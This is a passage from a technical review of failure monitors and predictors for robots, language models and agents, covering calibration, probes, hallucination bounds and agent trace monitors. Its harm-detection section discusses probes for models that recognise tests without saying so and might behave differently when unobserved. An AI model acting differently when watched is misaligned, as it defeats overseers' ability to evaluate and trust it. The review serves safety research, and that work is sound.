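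The comparison somewhat favors *Learn then Test* because it returned no threshold in 4 to 7 of the 14 cases, probably including the hardest ones, while the conformal methods returned one in all 14. Even if we count every missing threshold as a failure, *Learn then Test* met the false-alarm limit in 4 to 6 of the 14 cases, compared with 0 to 4 for the conformal methods.

Much of the remaining difference arises because *Learn then Test* leaves a safety margin, while a conformal threshold is designed to meet the limit only on average. With a limit of 20%, the *Learn then Test* thresholds led to a false-alarm rate of 15.5% on new tasks and caught 37% of failures early. The conformal threshold with a limit of 10% led to a false-alarm rate of 15.6% and caught 35% early. An engineer could therefore have obtained almost the same monitor by setting a stricter limit for the conformal method, but she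 wouldn't have known in advance how strict to make it.

No case passed at a false-alarm limit of 10% because the calibration sets were too small. Each had 66 to 90 successes, and the method had to allow for testing many thresholds. By the binomial formula, a threshold could pass only if it raised no false alarms among 66 successes, or at most one among 90, and it also had to catch enough failures early.

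The limits that passed are weak for a safety system. A monitor certified to detect 35% of failures early may give no timely warning of the other 65%. From the limits on false alarms and early detections, Podolinsky and colleagues compute a lower bound on alarm precision, which is 71% for limits of 20% and 35% respectively. This bound is high partly because the robot failed in about 58% of attempts. If it failed in 1%, the same formula would guarantee a precision of only 1.7%.

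Fourteen cases also give only rough percentages. Even if the cases were independent, seven successes out of seven would be compatible with a true success rate of 65%. These cases overlap, since three of them used the same set of new tasks and three others shared another set. The real robot had no certified threshold, because each calibration set had only 12 to 14 successes.

### Comparisons on real robots

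*ReAP* compares monitors trained with and without failures on the same real attempts. Its own monitor has two parts. A detector estimates the current risk from the camera images. A predictor uses the robot's next movements to forecast how the detector's internal representation will change, and estimates the future risk from that forecast. The monitor raises an alarm if either risk is too high.

In a failed attempt, the target risk rises steadily from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, so no one has to mark when the failure began. An image halfway through gets 0.5 whether the robot made its mistake early or late.

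The main measure averages two quantities. The first is the share of successful attempts in which the monitor raises no alarm. The second is the average score over failed attempts, where a detected failure scores the share of the attempt that remained when the alarm came and a missed failure scores 0. A monitor that never raises an alarm gets 0.5, as does one that always raises an alarm immediately.

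| Monitor | Learns from failures | Folding cloth | Stacking plates | Picking up cubes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RND | No | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| LogpZO | No | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| FIPER | No | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| SAFE | Yes | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| ReAP | Yes | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

On each task, the best monitor that learned from failures beat the best one that didn't by 5 or 6 points. These differences are small given that each task had only 40 test attempts. The plate-stacking test included about ten failures, so catching one more of them halfway through an attempt would raise the score by 2.5 points.

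In simulation, monitors that learn from failures did not always do better. RND, which learns only from successes, beat SAFE in one of four settings. FIPER had a higher balanced accuracy than ReAP in three settings, but its alarms came later in all three. In one of these, FIPER's alarms came on average 81% of the way through a failed attempt and ReAP's came 33% of the way through, counting missed failures as 100%.

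An earlier alarm is not always better, however. An alarm raised a fifth of the way through an attempt scores 0.8 whether it comes just before the robot's mistake, after it, or while the robot is still doing well and the alarm is a lucky guess. The measure that Podolinsky and colleagues use excludes alarms after the onset, but it too gives credit for lucky guesses.

Forecasting the effects of the robot's movements added information. The predictor's score fell from 0.68 to 0.62 when the researchers gave it movements from a different attempt at the same task. The forecast takes about 14 milliseconds, on top of the 67 that the robot's model takes.

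### Estimating risk with a learned Markov model

None of these monitors gives a guarantee for new tasks or new roads. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) proves a different kind of result, which assumes that the system behaves like a hidden Markov model. Such a system moves between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state, and the monitor receives only noisy observations.

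Suppose a plane is approaching a runway that ground vehicles sometimes cross. The state consists of the positions of the plane and the vehicles, but the cameras show the vehicles' positions only roughly. A monitor can use the observations so far to compute the probability of each state, and then the risk of a collision within a given number of steps. A monitor given all the true probabilities, which Skurka and colleagues call the ideal monitor, estimates this risk with the lowest possible mean squared error.

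In practice, an engineer has to learn the transition probabilities from simulated runs. The method therefore keeps an interval for each probability and reports the highest risk compatible with all the intervals. If every true probability lies in its interval, the reported risk is never lower than the ideal monitor's.

When the system has visited a state N more times and moved from there to a certain other state k times, each end of the interval changes as follows:

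new value = (n × old value + k)/(n + N),

where n is the weight of the earlier data. For an interval from 0.01 to 0.99 with a weight of 10, 27 moves in 90 visits give a new interval from 0.27 to 0.37. If the observed shares contradict the existing intervals, the method gives the old values less weight.

Skurka and colleagues prove that the intervals converge to the true probabilities as the number of samples goes to infinity, so the learned monitor converges to the ideal one. The engineer must know all the states of the system. The proof does not show how many samples are enough for a given accuracy.

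It also doesn't ensure that the monitor is cautious after a finite number of samples. If the true probability in the example were 0.25, 27 or more moves in 90 visits would still happen about one time in six, and the interval would then miss the true value. More data doesn't remove this problem. The interval's width shrinks roughly as 1/N, but the sampling error shrinks only as 1/√N, so a large sample can easily give an interval that narrowly misses the true value.

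Skurka and colleagues tested the learned monitor on known Markov models, so they could compute the ideal monitor for comparison. The learned monitor usually did not underestimate the risk. On a two-robot model with about 1,000 states, it almost never did, while a monitor that used a single estimate for each probability underestimated the risk for almost half of the observation sequences.

The results were worse when the assumptions failed or the model was large. When the researchers hid some of the variables in a small model of a board game, the monitor underestimated some risks. On an airport model with 10,760 states, all the learned monitors were far from the ideal one. On an airport model with 21,520 states, the experiment didn't finish within 12 hours. A street has many more possible states than these models, too many to list.

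### Does an alarm change the outcome?

An alarm is useful only if the response to it prevents the failure, and none of these three studies tested that. Stocco and Calzana scored their monitor on recorded drives, and Cheng and colleagues measured only how early the warnings came. In the robot trials of *ReAP*, the monitor ran during the attempts, but its alarms didn't affect what the robot did.

Podolinsky and colleagues also paused the robot when the probe raised an alarm. In one simulated example, the robot was about to put a bowl into the wrong compartment of a dish rack. A correction moved the gripper towards the right one, and the robot succeeded. In another example, a real robot that would have missed a toy mushroom picked it up after a similar correction. The paper doesn't measure how much such corrections raise the success rate. The corrections also require knowing what is about to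 go wrong. On new simulated tasks, the probe identified the type of failure in 20% to 26% of cases, averaged over types, compared with 14% for guessing.

Intervening can also cause failures. Suppose a monitor catches 77% of failures and raises false alarms on 12% of successes. Each alarm triggers an emergency manoeuvre, which prevents half of the failures caught but causes a failure in 5% of the false alarms. In 1,000 attempts with a failure rate of 10%, the manoeuvre prevents about 38 failures and causes about five. At a failure rate of 1%, it prevents about four and causes about six, so the system would fail less often without the monitor.

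Records of disengagements, in which a safety driver takes over from an automated car, could supply training data from real roads. But these records don't show what would have happened without the takeover. If a cautious driver takes over at every roadworks site, a monitor trained on the records learns to predict when the driver will take over, and some of the failures it predicts would never have occurred. An engineer could replay each takeover in a simulator to see whether the car would have crashed, but the labels would then depend on how realistic the simulator is.

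A randomised trial avoids this problem. The engineer lets the monitor intervene in a random half of the attempts and only records its alarms in the other half. She needs about 90 attempts in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 50% to 30% at the usual 5% significance level. That is feasible for a robot that stacks plates. For a drop from 1% to 0.5%, she needs about 4,700 in each half.

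## Failure predictors for language models and agents

An engineer can send a language model the same prompt a thousand times, whereas to repeat a robot's attempt she has to put every object back in place. The model's answers may differ because it usually picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random, according to the probabilities it computes. If seven out of ten answers are right, she has to decide whether to count the prompt as a failure or only the three wrong answers.

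### Failure per prompt and per answer

For a prompt x, the error probability η(x) is the share of the model's answers that would be wrong. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) estimates it by running a model 5 or 50 times on questions with known answers. The paper also studies rules that combine several answers into one result. The table applies such rules to two invented prompts and assumes that all wrong answers to a prompt are the same.

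| What counts as a failure | Prompt with 70% right answers | Prompt with 40% right answers |
|---|---|---|
| A single answer is wrong | 30% | 60% |
| The most common of five answers is wrong | 16% | 68% |
| All five answers are wrong | 0.2% | 8% |

With the threshold τ at 1/2, the second prompt is in the failure region if the engineer uses single answers or a majority vote, but not if one right answer out of five is enough. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, removes the randomness, so each prompt either always fails or never does.

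Repeated runs also remove an obstacle in Barber's theorem, whose proof relies on the engineer seeing only one outcome per input. With 50 runs, she can estimate η for a prompt with a standard error of at most 7 percentage points. But she needs the correct answer to do this, so she still has to predict η for new questions.

She can also define failure per answer, so that the failure region is a set of pairs, each containing a prompt and a wrong answer to it. A predictor that takes only the prompt as input gives every answer to that prompt the same score, which limits how well it can rank answers. If half of all prompts were like the first one in the table and half like the second, a predictor that gave each prompt's exact error probability would have an AUROC of only 0.65 on individual answers.

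### Generating and recognising valid answers

A detector that reads the answer has more information than one that reads only the input. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) shows what limits such a detector by relating a model's generation errors to the errors of a classifier that judges whether an answer is valid.

They build this classifier from the language model itself. It calls an answer valid if the model gives the answer a probability above a fixed threshold. The test examples are half correct answers from the training text and half wrong answers drawn at random. For any model and any error-free training text, Kalai and colleagues prove that

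err ≥ 2 err_iiv − max |V_c| / min |E_c| − δ.

The terms are:

- err, the share of the model's own answers that are wrong
- err_iiv, the classifier's error rate on the test examples ("iiv" stands for "Is it valid?")
- |V_c| and |E_c|, the numbers of valid and wrong answers to prompt c, with the threshold at 1/min |E_c|
- δ, the difference between the share of the model's answers that lie above the threshold and the share of training answers that do

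The proof is short when there is only one prompt. Twice the classifier's error rate equals the share of training answers below the threshold plus the share of wrong answers above it. Each wrong answer above the threshold has a probability of more than 1/|E|, so the share of wrong answers above it is at most the probability that the model generates one of them. The share of training answers below the threshold is within δ of the share of the model's answers there, and the valid answers among the model's have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|. The model's wrong answers above and below the threshold have a total probability of err, so twice the classifier's error rate is at most err + |V|/|E| + δ.

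A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so the middle term is about 0.5%. If the classifier errs on 10% of examples, the model gets at least 19.5% minus δ of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. If δ were large, simply rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its predictions.

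Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so nobody can infer them from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This prediction uses Alan Turing's idea that the share of facts seen once is an estimate of how much remains unseen.

A detector trained on the same text can't identify the right date for an unseen birthday either, but it may still be able to predict failure. If the model has to guess among 365 dates, it will be wrong 364 times in 365, so the detector only has to recognise that the fact is missing. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because half of its test examples are correct answers, whereas guesses are rarely correct. It also doesn't limit a detector that can look up the date or learn from labelled errors, which Karbasi and colleagues showed to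 be more informative than correct statements alone.

A model that recognised when it lacked a fact could answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that common benchmarks discourage this. Nine of the ten they examined grade answers only as right or wrong, so a guess never scores worse than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. At t = 0.75, this formula gives a deduction of 3 points, although the paper gives it as 2.

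### Predicting failure from the prompt

A predictor that needs only the prompt can predict failure before the model starts to answer. One kind, often called an assessor, learns from a description of the task. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) uses GPT-4o to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural sciences and how unusual the question is. The ratings run from 0 to 5 and agreed well with those of five people. For each base model, a simple classifier learns to predict wrong answers from these ratings.

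The ratings make a model's results comparable across different mixes of questions. Llama 3.1 405B correctly answered 62% of the questions that mainly tested natural sciences. If a benchmark repeated the hardest of them 500 times, the figure would fall below 40%, but the model's success rate at each level of difficulty would stay the same. In the study, these assessors predicted success better than assessors that used the text, especially on new tasks and benchmarks. *PredictaBoard* (2025) offers a common test of such transfer, in which assessors train on one benchmark, MMLU-Pro, and predict failures on another, BBH.

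Lugoloobi and colleagues instead apply probes to the base model's internal activations after it has processed the question but before it generates any text. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of these activations. They compare this probe with a classifier whose only input is which words occur in the question.

| Base model and task | Questions solved | AUROC, probe | AUROC, words only |
|---|---|---|---|
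| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, maths | 72% | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, maths, little reasoning | 87% | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, maths, medium reasoning | 91% | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, maths, long reasoning | 92% | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, programming | 14% | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, programming | 30% | 0.81 | 0.83 |

On programming, the word-based classifier did about as well as the probe, so the high AUROCs there are little evidence that the activations are useful. On maths, the probe was clearly better, but its advantage shrank as GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer. The activations before the first token can't include what the model will work out later. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network gave 0.76 for long reasoning but only 0.67 for medium, so it isn't clear how much information remains in the activations. If the trend holds, such probes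 may work less well on newer models that reason at length.

The probes can still save money. Lugoloobi and colleagues used them to choose which of several models should answer each question in a maths benchmark, and matched the accuracy of the best single model at 70% lower cost. This use doesn't require a guarantee on the miss rate, because a wrong prediction mostly wastes some computation.

How well a probe transfers depends on the subject of the questions. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on trivia questions to predict whether models with 7 to 70 billion parameters would answer correctly. The probes also predicted success on other sets of factual questions, and were better predictors than the models' stated confidence. On school maths problems, however, Lugoloobi and colleagues report that this approach reaches an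 AUROC of only about 0.6 to 0.7.

#### Success on similar tasks

Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) show in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* that testing a model on similar labeled tasks can mislead an engineer who has no labels for her own task. They gave models rows from 31 tables of medical, financial and other data, and asked them to predict one column from the others. Varying the column to predict produced 316 tasks.

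For GPT-4o-mini, only 19% of the variation in AUROC was between datasets, and the other 81% was between tasks from the same dataset. Many datasets had one column that the model predicted with an AUROC above 0.9 and another on which it did worse than chance. A hospital that finds that the model predicts one item in its records well therefore can't assume that it will predict another well.

Some columns are hard to predict by any method, so Ren and colleagues divided the model's AUROC by that of a conventional model trained on labelled data. The dataset explained 53% of the variation in this ratio. The language model does seem to be better at some subjects than others, but the engineer can't tell from this whether it is accurate enough for her task.

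The spread of a model's predicted probabilities was a much better guide to its performance on a task than the model's own estimate of how well it would do, which was useless for the smaller models. A model that gives almost every patient the same risk has probably found nothing useful in the data. For GPT-4o-mini, the average AUROC was 0.84 on tasks where the predicted probabilities had a standard deviation of at least 0.4, compared with 0.72 across all tasks.

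Ren and colleagues also tested whether the model's confidence could identify its errors on individual rows. The AUROC ranged from about 0.4 to nearly 0.9 and was highest on tasks the model already did well, so confidence is least helpful on the tasks with the most failures.

### Checking the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, which gives a detector more evidence than the answer alone. The detector in *Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) checks whether the equations are true, whether the model used the numbers in the question, whether each step relies only on known values, and whether the model computed what the question asked for. A classifier combines these checks with features of the text. Hegde tested the detector on 1,319 school maths problems with LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a 2023 model that solved only 28% of them.

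The AUROC was 0.741. Hegde attributes this limit to the kinds of mistakes the model makes, since 67.1% of the failed attempts in the training data contained no false equation. In one problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The model multiplied 16 by 3, subtracted 3 and then 4, and doubled the result to get $82 instead of $18. Every equation was true, but the first step made no sense. The detector flagged only 12% of the attempts that correctly carried out a wrong plan like this one, compared with 18% of correct attempts.

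Hegde's second method can catch such mistakes. It turns the written reasoning into a small program, changes one number in the question, and raises an alarm if the program's result differs from the model's answer to the changed question. With a price of $5, the program for the duck problem gave 205 and the model answered 450.

| Method | Attempts tested | Failure rate | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Alarm precision |
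|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the reasoning itself | 1,319 | 72% | 50% | 18% | 88% |
| Changing a number | 847 | 68% | 16% | 46% | 80% |

The second method misses far fewer failures but wrongly flags almost half of the correct attempts, often because the model gets the changed question wrong. It also works only if the model's mistakes are inconsistent, because a model that misreads both versions in the same way will pass. Hegde expects a stronger model to cause fewer false alarms but has not tested one. A stronger model's remaining errors could be more consistent and so harder to catch.

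A model may not be able to correct the errors a detector finds. Hegde had the model retry the 540 problems on which the first detector raised an alarm. Retrying corrected 12.3% of the wrong answers (the repair rate, R) but made 74.6% of the right ones wrong (the damage rate, D). Retrying helps only when alarm precision exceeds D/(R + D), which is 85.9% here. The detector's precision of 87.6% was just above this threshold, so retrying corrected 58 answers and made 50 wrong, a net gain of 8. A perfect detector would have gained only about 66 answers from the same number of retries.

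If the system withheld those 540 answers instead, it would accept 59% of its attempts, and 38.5% of the accepted answers would be right. That accuracy is better than 28% but still far too low to rely on.

### Watching an agent's actions

An agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps, for example to edit a program and run its tests. A monitor can look for warning signs in the sequence of actions without judging the text. *Automata from Agent Traces* reduces each step to a type of action, such as search, edit or submit. It builds a finite-state machine, a diagram with one state for each type of action and an arrow wherever one type followed another in the recorded runs. The monitor follows a new run through the diagram and can raise an alarm if the run keeps returning to the same states.

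On programming tasks, the looser of the monitor's two thresholds caught 85.2% of failures with 86.4% precision. But the agent failed in 84.3% of runs, so raising an alarm on every run would have been almost as precise. The reported figures match a test set of 337 failed and 63 successful runs, which would mean the monitor raised false alarms on 45 of the 63 successes (71%). If the agent failed in 10% of runs and the monitor's error rates stayed the same, only 12% of alarms would be correct.

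The stricter threshold is more useful, though it caught only 38 failures (11.3%) and caught them late, on average 59% of the way through the run. It raised no false alarms in 63 successful runs, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 4.6%.

A classifier can use more of the diagram's information, such as how often errors occur in each state. On the programming runs, its AUROC was 0.73 halfway through a run and 0.77 at the end. The study tested transfer between models on customer-service tasks that GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all attempted.

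| Tasks | AUROC, same model | AUROC, different model |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 0.926 | 0.773 |
| Retail | 0.749 | 0.681 |
| Telecom | 0.956 | 0.905 |

All four models followed the same paths through the diagram but took them with different frequencies. For some pairs of models, the AUROC fell to nearly 0.5. All four models date from early 2025, so the test doesn't show how well a monitor would work on later models.

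Simple rules for predicting failure can even be backwards on a new kind of task. Failed programming runs looped back to earlier states about twice as often as successful ones, but on web-browsing tasks the successful runs looped more, perhaps because finding a page takes exploration. A monitor that had learned from programming runs to treat loops as a sign of failure would raise more alarms on successful web-browsing runs than on failed ones.

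### Detecting harmful behaviour

An agent can complete its task and still cause harm, so a monitor for harmful behaviour needs labels for harm, not just task success. The same study used ATBench, a benchmark of 1,000 agent runs, about half labelled safe and half unsafe. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.894 on complete runs. Any harm has already happened by then, so the classifier is a tool for reviewing runs afterwards.

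The study gives no miss rate or false-alarm rate for this test. If the scores for safe and unsafe runs followed bell curves with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.894 would mean a miss rate of about 45% at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and 71% at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If one run in 1,000 were unsafe, fewer than 3% of the alarms at the 1% false-alarm rate would be correct.

Other researchers try to predict behaviour before the model answers. *Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026) forecasts the activations a model will have while writing its answer, then feeds them to probes trained on the activations of real answers. In all four groups of results, this predicted the behaviours in the study better than a probe on the prompt's activations, though some of the gains were small. Another language model, GPT-6 Luna, produced the labels, so the results measure agreement with its judgements. Predictions that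 reproduce its consistent errors would count as correct.

Deception is harder to label because the evidence may not appear in the text. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) examines the related problem of models that recognise a test without mentioning it. Such a model might behave differently outside the test. The label had to be observable, so the probes predicted whether the model would emit a particular marker.

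The best of ten probes had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four benchmarks when it read the activations just before the model began to reason. Another reached 0.931 on one benchmark, but its median was 0.485, slightly worse than chance. Testing that probe only on its best benchmark would have made it look nearly ready for use. Even the best probe would show only that a model had recognised a test, not that it was deceiving anyone.

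### Teaching people where a model fails

If a model's failures follow patterns that people can describe, users could learn when not to rely on it. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, looked for such patterns in questions already grouped by labels such as school subject. They counted a group as worth teaching if the model answered at least a third of its questions incorrectly. They also measured each group's coverage, the share of all the model's errors that fall in that group.

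On 4,900 school maths problems sorted by skill, GPT-3.5-turbo had five such groups, which covered 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a later model, had one, which covered 11.2%. (Stringham and colleagues excluded one skill with no correct answers as an outlier.) Better models may therefore have fewer failure patterns to teach users, who would have to learn new ones for each model.

Finding the patterns automatically is also difficult. Stringham and colleagues tested four methods and had a language model rate from 1 to 5 how well the resulting descriptions matched the known patterns. They say a description that scores 4 is detailed enough to teach, while one that scores 3 often leaves out something important. The simplest method, giving GPT-4o all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common, scored between 2.9 and 4.5. A method from earlier work, which first groups similar questions, never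 scored above 3.25.

They then taught 20 people about the strengths and weaknesses of GPT-3.5-turbo. Before and after the lesson, the participants decided whether they would use the model for each of the same 20 questions. Eighteen of them became better at anticipating its errors, and the average improvement was large. An earlier study with the same lesson had found no benefit, but it measured how many questions people answered correctly with the model's help, and someone who rightly distrusts the model may still not know the answer.

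The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions twice. Most participants were doctoral students in language processing or their friends, though participants without graduate training in computer science improved more.

The lesson also made people worse on some subjects. Their accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. Participants seem to have applied the descriptions to questions they didn't fit. A correct description of a failure region can mislead people who can't tell which questions belong to it.
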